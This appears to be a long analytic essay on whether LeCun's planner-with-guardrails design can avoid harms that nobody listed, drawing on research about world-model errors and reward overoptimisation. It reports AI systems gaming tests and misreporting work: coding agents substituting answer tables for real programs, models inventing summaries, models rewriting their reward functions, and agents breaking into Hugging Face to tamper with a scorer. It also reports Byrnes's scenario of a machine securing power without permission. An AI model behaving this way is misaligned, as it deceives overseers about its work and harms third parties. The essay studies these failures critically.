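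Because the designers decide when to release an upgrade, they could hold the search strength fixed until new faults stop appearing, then raise it a little and repeat, much as Proposition 4 limits how far the world may change between checks. LeCun's confidence depends on progress being slow enough for this. He told Fridman that getting all the parts of his design to work together would take at least a decade, and probably much more, although Digital Watch reports that he expects human-level AI within five to ten years. Even a decade could be too short if the designers learn little between upgrades, or if a competitor's release pushes them to upgrade too early.

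LeCun's other safeguard is a variety of AI systems. He told Fridman that many groups will build them, and that if one goes rogue, people can use the good ones against it. This would help with a fault in a single company's list. It would help much less if the companies had copied their guardrails from one another, or if their designers had all failed to imagine the same harm, because a planner used to guard against other planners also does not account for harms missing from its own cost function. Sharing lists would let every company benefit from one company's fixes, as turbojet manufacturers learn from one another's engine failures, but it would also spread any gaps in those lists.

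## Does a penalty term measure the harm it names?

A harm can have a penalty term and still go unpenalised. Suppose the designers of the table-clearing robot have added a penalty of 100 for hurting a person. When the planner compares plans, no injury has happened yet, so it can only calculate the penalty from a predicted state, which is a set of numbers. If those numbers are wrong, the planner may apply no penalty to a plan in which the robot burns somebody.

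### From an injury to a number

Say the robot is about to carry a pan of hot oil past somebody's arm. Four things have to work before the penalty counts against this plan:

1. The sensors have to pick up whatever makes the plan dangerous, such as the heat of the pan.
2. The learned representation, which compresses the sensor readings into a state, has to keep that information.
3. The world model has to predict that the pan will touch the arm.
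4. The penalty function has to return a large number for the predicted state in which it does.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested parts of this chain on a real robot arm. In one task the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safety filter, a learned component that overrides the robot when it predicts a failure, decided when to lift. The filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials when it had only a colour camera, and in none when it also had an infrared camera.

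A routine check might not have revealed the problem. A simple classifier correctly labelled 87% of the colour images as safe or overheated, but its accuracy was only 63% when the two classes counted equally.

In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera showed a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. The camera-only world model had predicted a spill with probability below 0.2 for more than half of the short action sequences that caused one. A planner that minimised average cost, with a weight of 100 on spills, would have added a penalty of less than 20 to each of those sequences. When the robot also had a touch sensor on its finger, the model made this mistake only once.

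The representation can fail even with good sensors. If it gives a harmless state and a harmful state the same numbers, no penalty function can tell them apart. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines how this affects safety filters. A filter set to let through hardly any failures has to block the harmless state too. Of the three designs the paper compares, the one with a separate encoder for safety information blocked the fewest safe actions. LeCun wants world models to drop irrelevant details, so someone has to know in advance which details a guardrail will need.

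A penalty term can also miss a harm because the world model fails to predict it. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that must keep out of two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the researchers had the model predict a drive into that region, it predicted that the car would jump straight back out to a safe place. A penalty for being in the region would have added nothing, even while working as written, because the model predicted that the car would be outside it.

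### Why the errors don't cancel out

An error in the chain can make the penalty too high or too low. If the world model wrongly predicts a burn, the plan gets a high penalty and the planner picks another, so the robot loses a few seconds. If the model misses a burn, the penalty stays low and the planner may carry out the plan. Searching for the plan with the lowest penalty therefore filters out most of the false alarms but keeps the missed injuries.

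Suppose each of the four links passes on an injury correctly 99 times in 100, independently of the others. All four then work about 96% of the time. If the planner's search finds 1,000 plans that are fast because they hurt somebody, about 39 of them will score as harmless, and the planner needs only one. If it finds 100,000 such plans, about 3,900 will score as harmless. Even if the designers halved the error rate, a search that found a hundred times as many harmful plans would still find more that score as harmless.

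### Byrnes's critique of the intrinsic cost

LeCun's 2022 paper contains only a few phrases about how a machine would recognise human pain or joy. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes tries to fill in the details. He imagines people rating frames of the robot's video from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether anybody nearby is in pain and whether a human is praising the robot. Engineers train a network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze it and place it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes admits that he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind.

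He finds that such a network could give an excellent score to a room of people strapped to beds on morphine drips, thanking the machine for keeping the drug flowing. The ratings would all be accurate, so the fault is in what the designers asked for. His more technical objection is that the network has to score situations far from anything the raters saw, and the machine's search looks for situations the network scores wrongly. In his toy example, a machine that scores well by watching films of happy people starts editing its own films and finds that certain odd textures score even higher.

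The same difficulty arises in the critic. It learns from past situations, but a machine that can invent new technology could consider plans unlike any of them. If the critic wrongly gives one of these plans a very low cost, a wide search will tend to find it.

Byrnes also objects to the drives LeCun suggests for the machine's own benefit. If a low battery is penalised and the world model predicts that people may not recharge it, plans to secure a power supply without permission will score better. He doesn't think deleting such terms would be enough, because curiosity may be necessary for the machine to learn, and many ordinary goals give a machine similar reasons to seek control. This part of the critique applies mainly to machines that plan far ahead, since a machine that plans only short tasks gains little from securing its own power supply.

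A commenter pointed out that the cost module probably reads the world model's internal, or latent, variables rather than raw video. LeCun's paper supports this, since it describes the input as either the state that the perception module produces or a future state that the world model predicts. Byrnes replied that he had considered this reading, and that it might make the score model's errors less severe without removing them. A strange texture would cause an error in the penalty only if it also changed the representation. But labelling would become harder, because people would have to judge a long row of numbers instead of a video frame, and those numbers may reflect how the machine interprets a scene as well as what is in it. Designers could label the video and then encode it, but a predicted future state has no video to label.

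### A fixed penalty and a changing representation

Byrnes also noticed a conflict in the design. The world model keeps learning, so the meaning of its latent variables can change, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to be immutable.

This could disable a guardrail. Suppose a state has just two numbers, z = (z₁, z₂), where z₁ measures injury and z₂ measures how wet the floor is. The penalty is 100 × z₁, so an injury on a dry floor, (1, 0), gets a penalty of 100. Further training then rotates the representation by a quarter turn, and the same injury becomes (0, 1). The penalty is still calculated as 100 × z₁, so the injury now gets a penalty of zero.

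Training need not prevent this. If R is the rotation and the old model predicted the next state as Pred(z, a), then the new model can predict it as

Pred′(z′, a) = R Pred(R⁻¹z′, a), where z′ = Rz

and its predictions are exactly as accurate as before. The task cost may survive too. If it is the distance between the predicted state and the goal, as in DINO-WM, rotating both leaves it unchanged. The robot would keep clearing tables as well as ever while its penalty for injuries measured something else, so its owners would have no reason to suspect a fault. Real changes would be messier than a clean rotation, and some of them would harm the robot's performance enough for people to notice.

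Another commenter suggested treating "immutable" as "learning very slowly". The world model's higher levels would change only between versions of the machine, perhaps very little over any five years, giving people time to update and check the penalty. Engineers can also freeze the encoder, as DINO-WM does, and train only the predictor. The encoder's outputs then keep their meaning, but the machine cannot learn to represent a hazard that the encoder never captured. Or engineers could refit the penalty after every update, using a stored set of labelled injuries. That seems the most practical repair, although the guardrail would then change if the labels did.

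*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a related post, is more hopeful about this architecture because the planner predicts states explicitly, so people who can decode those states could check a plan for catastrophes before the machine acts. Commenters doubted that anyone could reliably find a concept such as "human" in a world model that one of them called a "shifting inscrutable mess". The post's author replied that decoding a predicted state should still be much easier than working out an ordinary policy network's goals. This seems right, and an inspector could catch a penalty that had come to track the wrong variable. But if the world model fails to predict the hazard, the plan will look harmless to the inspector.

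### Learning the penalty from people

Nobody can write a formula for "a person is hurt" in terms of latent variables, so the natural alternative is to learn one from human judgements, much as Barnett proposed for outcomes in general. People recognise burns, crushed fingers and scalds without defining injury, so a network trained on enough of their labels can cover cases that no designer wrote down. However, the network learns whatever distinguishes the examples. If the injured people in the training videos nearly always cry out, it may learn to detect cries, and a planner would then favour plans that injure people without making them cry out.

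The standard measurements of this effect come from language models, which developers often train with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. A reward is a penalty with the sign reversed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, to save money. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of the labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then selected answers that the proxies scored highly.

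As they optimised harder, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they took the proxy's favourite from n candidate answers, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would otherwise write. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at d = α/β. The formula, fitted on selections from up to 1,000 candidates, also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

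Larger proxies and more data slowed the decline. A penalty on the divergence did no more than stopping early would have. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more, since models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same d. This suggests that the danger came from the amount of selection rather than the ability of the system producing the candidates, although only two sizes were compared. The gold model stood in for real people, so the experiment leaves out any mistakes they would make in their labels.

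Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much data a given amount of optimisation needs. They concluded that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the results fitted the dependence on M well. Over that range, √log M rises by only about 40%.

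The result also gives a stopping rule, which is that K should grow no faster than log M. When a system picks the best of n candidates, K is close to log n − 1, so n can grow very roughly in proportion to M, the number of comparisons. If this carried over to planners, which the paper does not test, a planner that compared a billion plans would need far more human judgements than anyone is likely to collect. However, the paper's theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, and a penalty for injuries might generalise better than this assumes.

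### Planners that exploit their world models

A planner can go wrong in the same way without any learned penalty, because its world model is learned too. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied the cross-entropy method, a common search procedure that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples 300 more around those, and repeats. They executed the current plan after every round. In a task called Wall, where an agent must get through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout the standard 30 rounds.

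They traced the fault to the training data. The agent moved two units for each unit of action in the video frames but only one in the stored positions, so the model underestimated how far an action would move it. The search found actions that exploited this mistake. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs, but at round 20 only 44% did. The predicted cost was hardly better than chance for distinguishing plans that still worked from those that had stopped working.

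This happens to only some planners. The researchers tested thirteen combinations of model, task and search method. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

These experiments measured only whether the agent reached its goal, and none of them included a guardrail. But the search minimises the sum of the distance and the penalty, so it would exploit an underestimate of either one. On Wall, an agent that stopped each search after 10 rounds and could make a second plan reached its goal 88% of the time. Replanning may help less with injuries, because a robot that misses a doorway can try again, but a second plan cannot undo a burn.

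### How well do the defences work?

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on Wall, each with a single search and no second attempt:

| Remedy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise plans on which five world models disagree | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Retrain the model on corrected positions | 82% |

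The usual way to detect predictions that a planner shouldn't trust is to penalise disagreement among an ensemble of models. This cannot detect a mistake that all the models share, and models trained on the same wrong positions may well share one. The round-trip check uses a small extra network to infer, from the predicted states, which actions would have produced them. If these don't match the planned actions, the plan receives a penalty. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time, but on PointMaze, a maze task, it reduced success from the ordinary planner's 100% to 92%.

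Retraining a world model on the cases that the planner exploits resembles patching a guardrail list, and its record is mixed. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, tested it in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) on planners that adjust their actions by following the gradient of the cost. They ran each plan in a simulator, recorded the actual outcome and trained the model on it. The success rate rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze but stayed at 80% on Wall and 76% on PushT, where the agent pushes a block into place.

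The researchers got better results by slightly altering the training examples, in whatever direction most increased the model's error, and retraining the model to predict correctly anyway. Success rose to 96% on Wall, 92% on PushT and 98% on PointMaze. They conclude that covering more situations is not enough. Training on the altered examples also made the predicted cost change more smoothly with the actions and removed many false low points where a gradient search can get stuck.

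Seo and colleagues treat uncertainty as a failure, so when their ensemble's predictions for an action differ too much, their safety filter acts as though the robot were about to cause a known harm. They measure this disagreement from the action and the current state together, because a predicted state can look normal even when the prediction is wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that tracks how far recent predictions were from the sensor readings that followed and assumes the worst state within that margin, so it becomes more cautious as the model's errors grow. These methods address errors in prediction. A designer who doubts the penalty function itself could have the planner prepare for several possible penalty functions.

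Penalising the unfamiliar also makes a machine less useful. Byrnes sees some promise in keeping a machine close to what it has already learned, but he warns that the obvious ways to do this would cripple its ability to learn new things or do research. The restriction would probably matter less for a household robot than for a machine that designs medicines.

Designers can measure how much a planner exploits its model by executing its plans and counting the failures, as Tian and colleagues did. Doing the same for injuries would require a great many runs in a simulator that represents injuries correctly, including those the world model misses. Even if a robot got through 148 simulated dinners without hurting anyone, its true injury rate could still plausibly be as high as one dinner in fifty.

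## Does stronger search make an incomplete objective fail more often?

A robot that hurt nobody in 148 simulated dinners may still hurt somebody after an update lets it compare more plans. In a simple case, we can calculate how fast the risk could grow.

Suppose one in every 1,000 plans the robot might consider carries an unlisted harm, and each of these plans costs less than every safe plan. The robot draws n plans at random, independently of one another, and carries out the cheapest. It avoids the harm only if all n plans are safe, so the probability that it picks a harmful one is:

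P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The middle column of this table gives the result for different amounts of search. The last column gives the result after the designers have extended their list until only one plan in 10,000 carries an unlisted harm.

| Plans compared | Risk if 1 plan in 1,000 is harmful | Risk if 1 plan in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% |
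| 100,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

When harmful plans that the penalties miss are rare, the risk depends almost entirely on their share of all plans multiplied by the number of plans the robot compares. If the designers cut that share to a tenth and the robot then compares ten times as many plans, the risk is about the same as before. To keep the risk at 1% for a planner that compares a billion plans, the designers would have to leave no more than about one such plan in 100 billion.

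Search is probably also easier to improve than coverage. If the robot has ten possible actions at each step, planning one step further ahead gives it ten times as many sequences to choose from, and a faster computer lets it compare more of them. Designers improve coverage by thinking of more harms, and they have usually thought of the obvious ones already.

### When more search does no damage

The calculation depends mainly on the assumption that harmful plans score better on the robot's objective than safe ones. If harm is unrelated to score, the best-scoring plan is harmful one time in 1,000, however many plans the robot compares. If every harmful plan scores worse than every safe one, the robot does harm only when all n of its plans are harmful, so more search makes it safer. For example, a robot that knocks over a chair and then has to steer around it loses time, so a better search would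 avoid this even if nobody had written a penalty for knocking over chairs.

Even a small time saving can bring the danger back. Suppose safe plans take 5 to 15 minutes and harmful plans take 4 to 14, with every time in each range equally likely. A tenth of the harmful plans then take under 5 minutes, so one plan in 10,000 is faster than every safe plan. The risk is therefore at least as high as the figures in the last column of the table.

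Real planners don't draw their plans independently, and this could change the result in either direction. The cross-entropy method concentrates its search near the best-scoring plans it has found, so it may reach a harmful plan that scores well much sooner than random drawing would. Or it may settle near an ordinary plan and compare thousands of near copies, which together count for little more than one independent draw.

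The share of harmful plans can also be exactly zero. If a guardrail term covers a harm completely and has a large enough weight, the planner will not choose that harm however much it searches. A short list of such terms could therefore be safe at any search strength, provided that no harm missing from the list ever improves a plan's score. Experiments are needed to determine whether that condition is realistic.

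### Larger agents with faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. They wrote nine deliberately faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments and trained agents of different sizes on each, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then measured the results with a "true" reward that was not used in training.

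Larger agents generally earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less true reward. In one of these five, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short journeys, while the proxy favoured a high average speed. Small agents merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped the car before it could merge. This left its passengers stuck but kept the average speed high, because the cars already on the motorway far outnumbered it and could keep moving fast.

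In four of the five cases, the behaviour changed abruptly when the agents passed a certain size. A series of harmless upgrades would therefore be weak evidence about the next one, which is a problem for designers who hope to raise search strength gradually and fix faults as they appear. Small steps might still limit how many new faults arrive at once. Pan and colleagues also tried several automatic detectors, which compared each new agent with a trusted one. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

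Making the plans more varied had a similar effect. When the researchers let the simulated cars control their acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same, so a designer watching only the proxy would have missed the decline.

The type of fault seems to have mattered. The true reward fell in only one of the four cases where the proxy gave too little weight to something it included, but in four of the five where it measured the wrong thing or only part of the right one. Nine cases is a very small sample, but the results suggest that designers should worry more about a missing or mistaken term than about a weight that is somewhat too low.

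The case that most resembles an unlisted harm involved an agent that set social-distancing rules during a simulated COVID outbreak. Its reward covered public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger agents tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public might not tolerate strict rules before seeing many infections. Many people would call it good policy, so the size of the loss in an experiment like this depends on what the researchers choose as the true reward.

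In the remaining four cases, larger agents did no damage. One was a version of the video game Riverraid, in which the proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Better pilots survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points, so both rewards rose. In this case, the plans people dislike do not score better on the proxy.

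Checking whether the proxy and true rewards usually agree does not reliably show designers in advance whether stronger search will lower the true reward. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two rewards in nearly every case, including most of those where the true reward fell, and a negative correlation only in the motorway case. A correlation describes the plans an agent ordinarily produces, but a stronger search can find an unusual plan on which the two rewards disagree.

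### A search over computer programs

The agents in these experiments learned fixed habits from their rewards, whereas a planner compares candidates each time it acts. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to a planner. It gave AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see a written specification and a set of tests that checked each feature separately. They never saw a second set of tests, which checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required.

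A separate search program repeatedly asked the coding agents for new versions and used the visible tests to decide which to keep or develop further. The visible tests therefore correspond to a planner's written objective, and the hidden tests to what people want. Zhao and colleagues measured the difference between the pass rates on the two sets of tests.

In the task of writing a compiler for the C programming language, the search found these two versions:

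| Version | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine compiler of 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| A table of 2,900 lines holding answers to the visible tests | 97% | 0% |

The search had the genuine compiler first, then replaced it with the table because the table scored higher on the only measure the search used.

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether longer searches would correct such errors. The typical gap never closed, and among the worst runs it often widened. With one search strategy, though, which always kept the best version found so far, the typical gap stayed fairly flat as the search continued. More search gives a coding agent more chances both to write a good program and to find one that only passes the tests.

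Zhao and colleagues also added visible tests that combined features, the equivalent of a longer guardrail list. The gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for a database program, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. They suggest that extra tests help when the agent could already do the work but had no incentive to, and can backfire when the work is too difficult for it.

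The gap overstates how much cheating there was, because deliberate tricks like the table were rare. More often, a program's parts worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. This distinction matters less for a planner, because a search keeps whatever scores well, whether or not anything in the system was trying to cheat. But it weakens one of the paper's results. The gap in the worst runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, and some of that growth would presumably occur without any cheating, since large programs have more ways to go wrong.

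### Do more capable models cheat less?

In *SpecBench*, language models that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam passed about as many visible tests as weaker models, but more of the hidden ones. Even the best models still had a gap between their visible and hidden pass rates, but the gap was smaller for more capable models, which is the opposite of what the simple arithmetic predicts.

One likely reason is that a capable model can do the work properly and doesn't need to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) provides some support for this. It tested five models on three puzzle games with built-in opportunities to cheat, each at five levels of difficulty. In most combinations of model and game, the model cheated more often as the game got harder.

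Stronger search helps a planner find better safe plans as well as more harmful shortcuts. If the safe plans improve faster than the shortcuts, the risk of harm can fall.

How far this helps depends on whether a safe plan can reach the best possible score. In *SpecBench* it can, because the researchers supplied a genuine program for every task, each of which passes all the tests, and no trick can score above 100%. A robot that scores plans by how long they take has no such cap, so even with the trolley it could gain a few seconds by skipping a precaution.

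Zhao and colleagues suggest, as another explanation, that stronger models are better at working out what the specification is meant to achieve. A planner would benefit much less from this understanding, because it chooses by its written cost alone.

### Specification gaming in frontier models

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well by the stated measure but isn't what the developers or users wanted. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested leading models of 2025 in eight settings, most of them unrelated to programming. In one, a model working as a sales assistant could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. Some models invented a summary in the right format, and the automatic check tested only the format.

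Every model gamed its instructions at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often. Such large differences between companies' models suggest that training matters a great deal, and the researchers tested this directly with four pairs of open models. The second model in each pair had received extra reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. It gamed its instructions more often in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. On average, the increase was much larger in programming tasks, which may be because the training included many of them.

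Letting a trained model reason for longer, which is more like giving a planner more time to search, had a smaller effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning. The evidence that longer reasoning by itself makes a language model cheat is therefore fairly weak, and weaker than the evidence that optimising its training reward does.

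Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also told the models not to use the particular trick that each setting allowed, which is roughly what a designer does by adding a guardrail term. The instruction reduced gaming in every model except one that already had a low rate. It almost eliminated gaming in the sales setting but helped much less in the programming tasks. The researchers point out that they knew exactly which trick to forbid. Developers of real-world systems would not know every trick, so their instructions would probably help less.

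An earlier study by Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported in 2025 that reasoning models gamed a chess task. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, accepts the finding as a positive result but is cautious about how well it would carry over to other situations. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues raise the same concern, calling the chess task a single toy setting.

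The review also covers a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that became increasingly easy to game. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate it. Even if a model did something like this in only one of every 1,000 tasks, it would almost certainly do it at least once in 10,000 independent tasks.

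### How cheating changes a measurement

Evaluators face a version of the same problem when they measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR had reported models gaming its software tasks in 2025, mainly OpenAI's o3. In June 2026 it tried to measure a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got three very different answers, as METR (2026) explains:

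| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. It doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it doesn't think the model is far more capable than its rivals. But the test itself scored cheating and honest work the same, and the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than twenty only because people classified some of the successes differently.

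METR detected a higher rate of cheating in the model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. This makes it hard to conclude from *SpecBench* that the problem will fade as models improve. It does not establish the opposite trend either, because METR believes the wording of the tasks and prompts also affects how often models cheat, and developers may have trained their models on quite different rewards.

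### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined records of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

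LeCun is not alarmed by such incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, a Fortune article, that they are "totally preventable". He said the agents "are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them, which he called leaky and horribly designed.

If LeCun is right that the agents did as they were asked, the incident is an example of an incomplete objective failing. The agents were trying to raise a score that, whatever it included, did not make breaking into another company unattractive enough. A planner with the same gap in its objective would behave the same way.

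The remedy he suggests, a secure sandbox, also differs from a guardrail term because it prevents an agent from carrying out a whole class of plans, including those that nobody has thought to penalise. It suits a test on a company's own computers, but would be much less useful for a household robot, which has to work among the people it might hurt.

LeCun could fairly reply that these were language-model agents without the hard-wired guardrails he proposes. Unauthorised access to other people's computers is also an obvious harm to list before a test of hacking. The incident therefore supports the claim that systems will use whatever route their objective leaves open more strongly than the claim that careful designers could not have foreseen this one.

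Given the finding about motive, adding penalties to a scorer that agents can reach may not help, because they can try to deceive or alter the whole scorer. LeCun's planner seems less vulnerable to this because it applies its present cost function to predicted states inside the machine. A plan to change the cost function later would not in itself lower the plan's cost now. The planner can still benefit from states that a penalty term scores wrongly, and from hiding faults that would lead its designers to send a patch.

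The finding also shows that LeCun's phrase "what they've been asked to do" is accurate only if it refers to the written measure. The agents did pursue a high score, but nobody running a test of hacking ability wants agents to pass by tampering with the scorer. A planner does what its designers ask in the same sense, by optimising the objective they wrote.

### Tests on planners with guardrail terms

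These language-model agents differ from LeCun's planner because their behaviour comes from training, not from an explicit cost function that adds a penalty to each plan they consider. They may notice a shortcut and not take it, as the Claude models often seemed to. A planner always picks the lowest-cost plan it finds, so with the same options as a coding agent, it would probably exploit a gap in its objective more consistently. But most current planners choose among movements in a small simulated world, where there are far fewer gaps to find.

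Planners with explicit guardrail terms do exist. The cost function in *Navigation World Models* (2024), which describes a system that plans a robot's route by predicting what it would see, has almost the form LeCun proposes:

cost = −(similarity to the goal) + Σₜ I(aₜ ∉ A_valid) + Σₜ I(sₜ ∉ S_safe)

Each I is a large penalty when an action is invalid or a predicted state is unsafe, and zero otherwise. To keep the robot away from a cliff, a designer would leave the states at the cliff's edge out of S_safe. The planner then uses the cross-entropy method to search for the lowest-cost route. *OpenNWM* (2026), a later navigation system, also includes the safety of predicted states in its planning cost.

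Other designs handle the listed harms differently. *SafeDreamer* (2023) learns one model of reward and another of cost, uses both to assess each imagined sequence of actions, and chooses from the safe ones. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) uses LeWorldModel, a learned world model of the type LeCun favours. It plans under explicit constraint functions and allows for uncertainty in the model's predictions.

These systems are counterexamples to the complaint that guardrail terms exist only in diagrams. But the rate at which a planner breaks its listed constraints measures only how well it avoids the harms that somebody has named.

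A direct test would need harms that the experimenters can count but the planner's objective leaves out. They could build a simulated kitchen with ten kinds of accident, write penalties for five, and have the planner compare 100 plans for each dinner, then 1,000, then 10,000. If the five unlisted accidents became more common as the search grew, and the listed ones did not, this would be much better evidence than anything from language models. If the unlisted accidents stayed as rare as they were with 100 plans, LeCun's critics would have to explain why.

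Published experiments of this kind are hard to find. The nearest result on a planner may be from Tian and colleagues, whose plans in the Wall task failed more often as the search continued, but a faulty world model caused those failures, not an unlisted harm. The kitchen experiment would not be especially difficult to run. Its result would depend heavily on how often the unlisted accidents saved time, so the experimenters would need to take that frequency from real kitchens instead of choosing it themselves.

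## Can a general penalty on side effects cover harms nobody listed?

Each of the five unlisted accidents in that simulated kitchen would leave the room different from how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. An impact penalty applies to any such change. If it works, designers no longer have to predict particular harms, because a cracked tile and a scalded cat both count as changes even if nobody thought of them.

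### Holding everything else still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that an incomplete objective can do unlimited damage, also proved that it does none if the robot leaves the omitted attributes alone. Write s_J for the attributes the proxy includes and s_K for those it omits. The designers set the proxy to

Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁽⁰⁾)

which is people's own utility with every omitted attribute fixed at its starting value. Proposition 2 states that if the robot keeps s_K at its starting value, the proxy equals people's utility. The proof is a single substitution, since U(s) = U(s_J, s_K⁽⁰⁾) = Ũ(s_J) in every state the robot may visit. Any gain on the proxy is therefore a real gain.

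The restriction can also prevent the robot from achieving anything. This happens with the website that starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. If diversity and well-being must stay at 7, their squares use 98 of the budget of 100, and revenue and engagement are already as high as the remaining 2 allows. Utility stays at 16, although 20 is possible.

The procedure in Proposition 5 removes this limit by letting people change the proxy as they go. At each check, they list only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot keeps the others fixed. On the website, the robot first trades well-being for revenue until both are at 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. After the next check, it trades diversity for engagement in the same way, and utility reaches 20. According to the proposition, this procedure converges to the best feasible state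 if utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex, which roughly means that each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and uses more resources than the last.

However, people still have to compare the sensitivities of all the attributes at each check. Designers also have to tell the robot which attributes to hold still, and they cannot include the carpet if they have never thought of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it is difficult to avoid affecting a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes", and expect it to remain hard to do robustly. Other researchers have tried to limit changes to the world as a whole, which might keep the omitted attributes roughly still without anyone naming them.

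### A vase in the way

Suppose a robot has to cross a room as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest route. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use this example to show how a penalty could protect the vase without mentioning vases. Written as a cost, their objective is

total cost = task cost + β Σₜ d(sₜ; s′ₜ)

Here s′ₜ is the baseline, the state with which the robot compares the actual state sₜ. The function d measures how far the two differ, and β is a weight. Their own measure, relative reachability, counts the states that the robot could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach:

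d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

|S| is the number of possible states, and R(x; s) measures how easily the robot can get from x to s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the robot can get there at all and 0 if it can't. Another version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.

Suppose the robot can be in any of ten places and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes 20 states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 20. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only 10, so d = 10/20 = 0.5. If β is 10 and the task cost is the time in minutes, a 4-minute direct route that breaks the vase totals 4 + 10 × 0.5 = 9, while a 6-minute detour totals 6, so the robot takes the detour. A robot making an omelette would still break the eggs if the task cost of failing to make the omelette were higher than the penalty.

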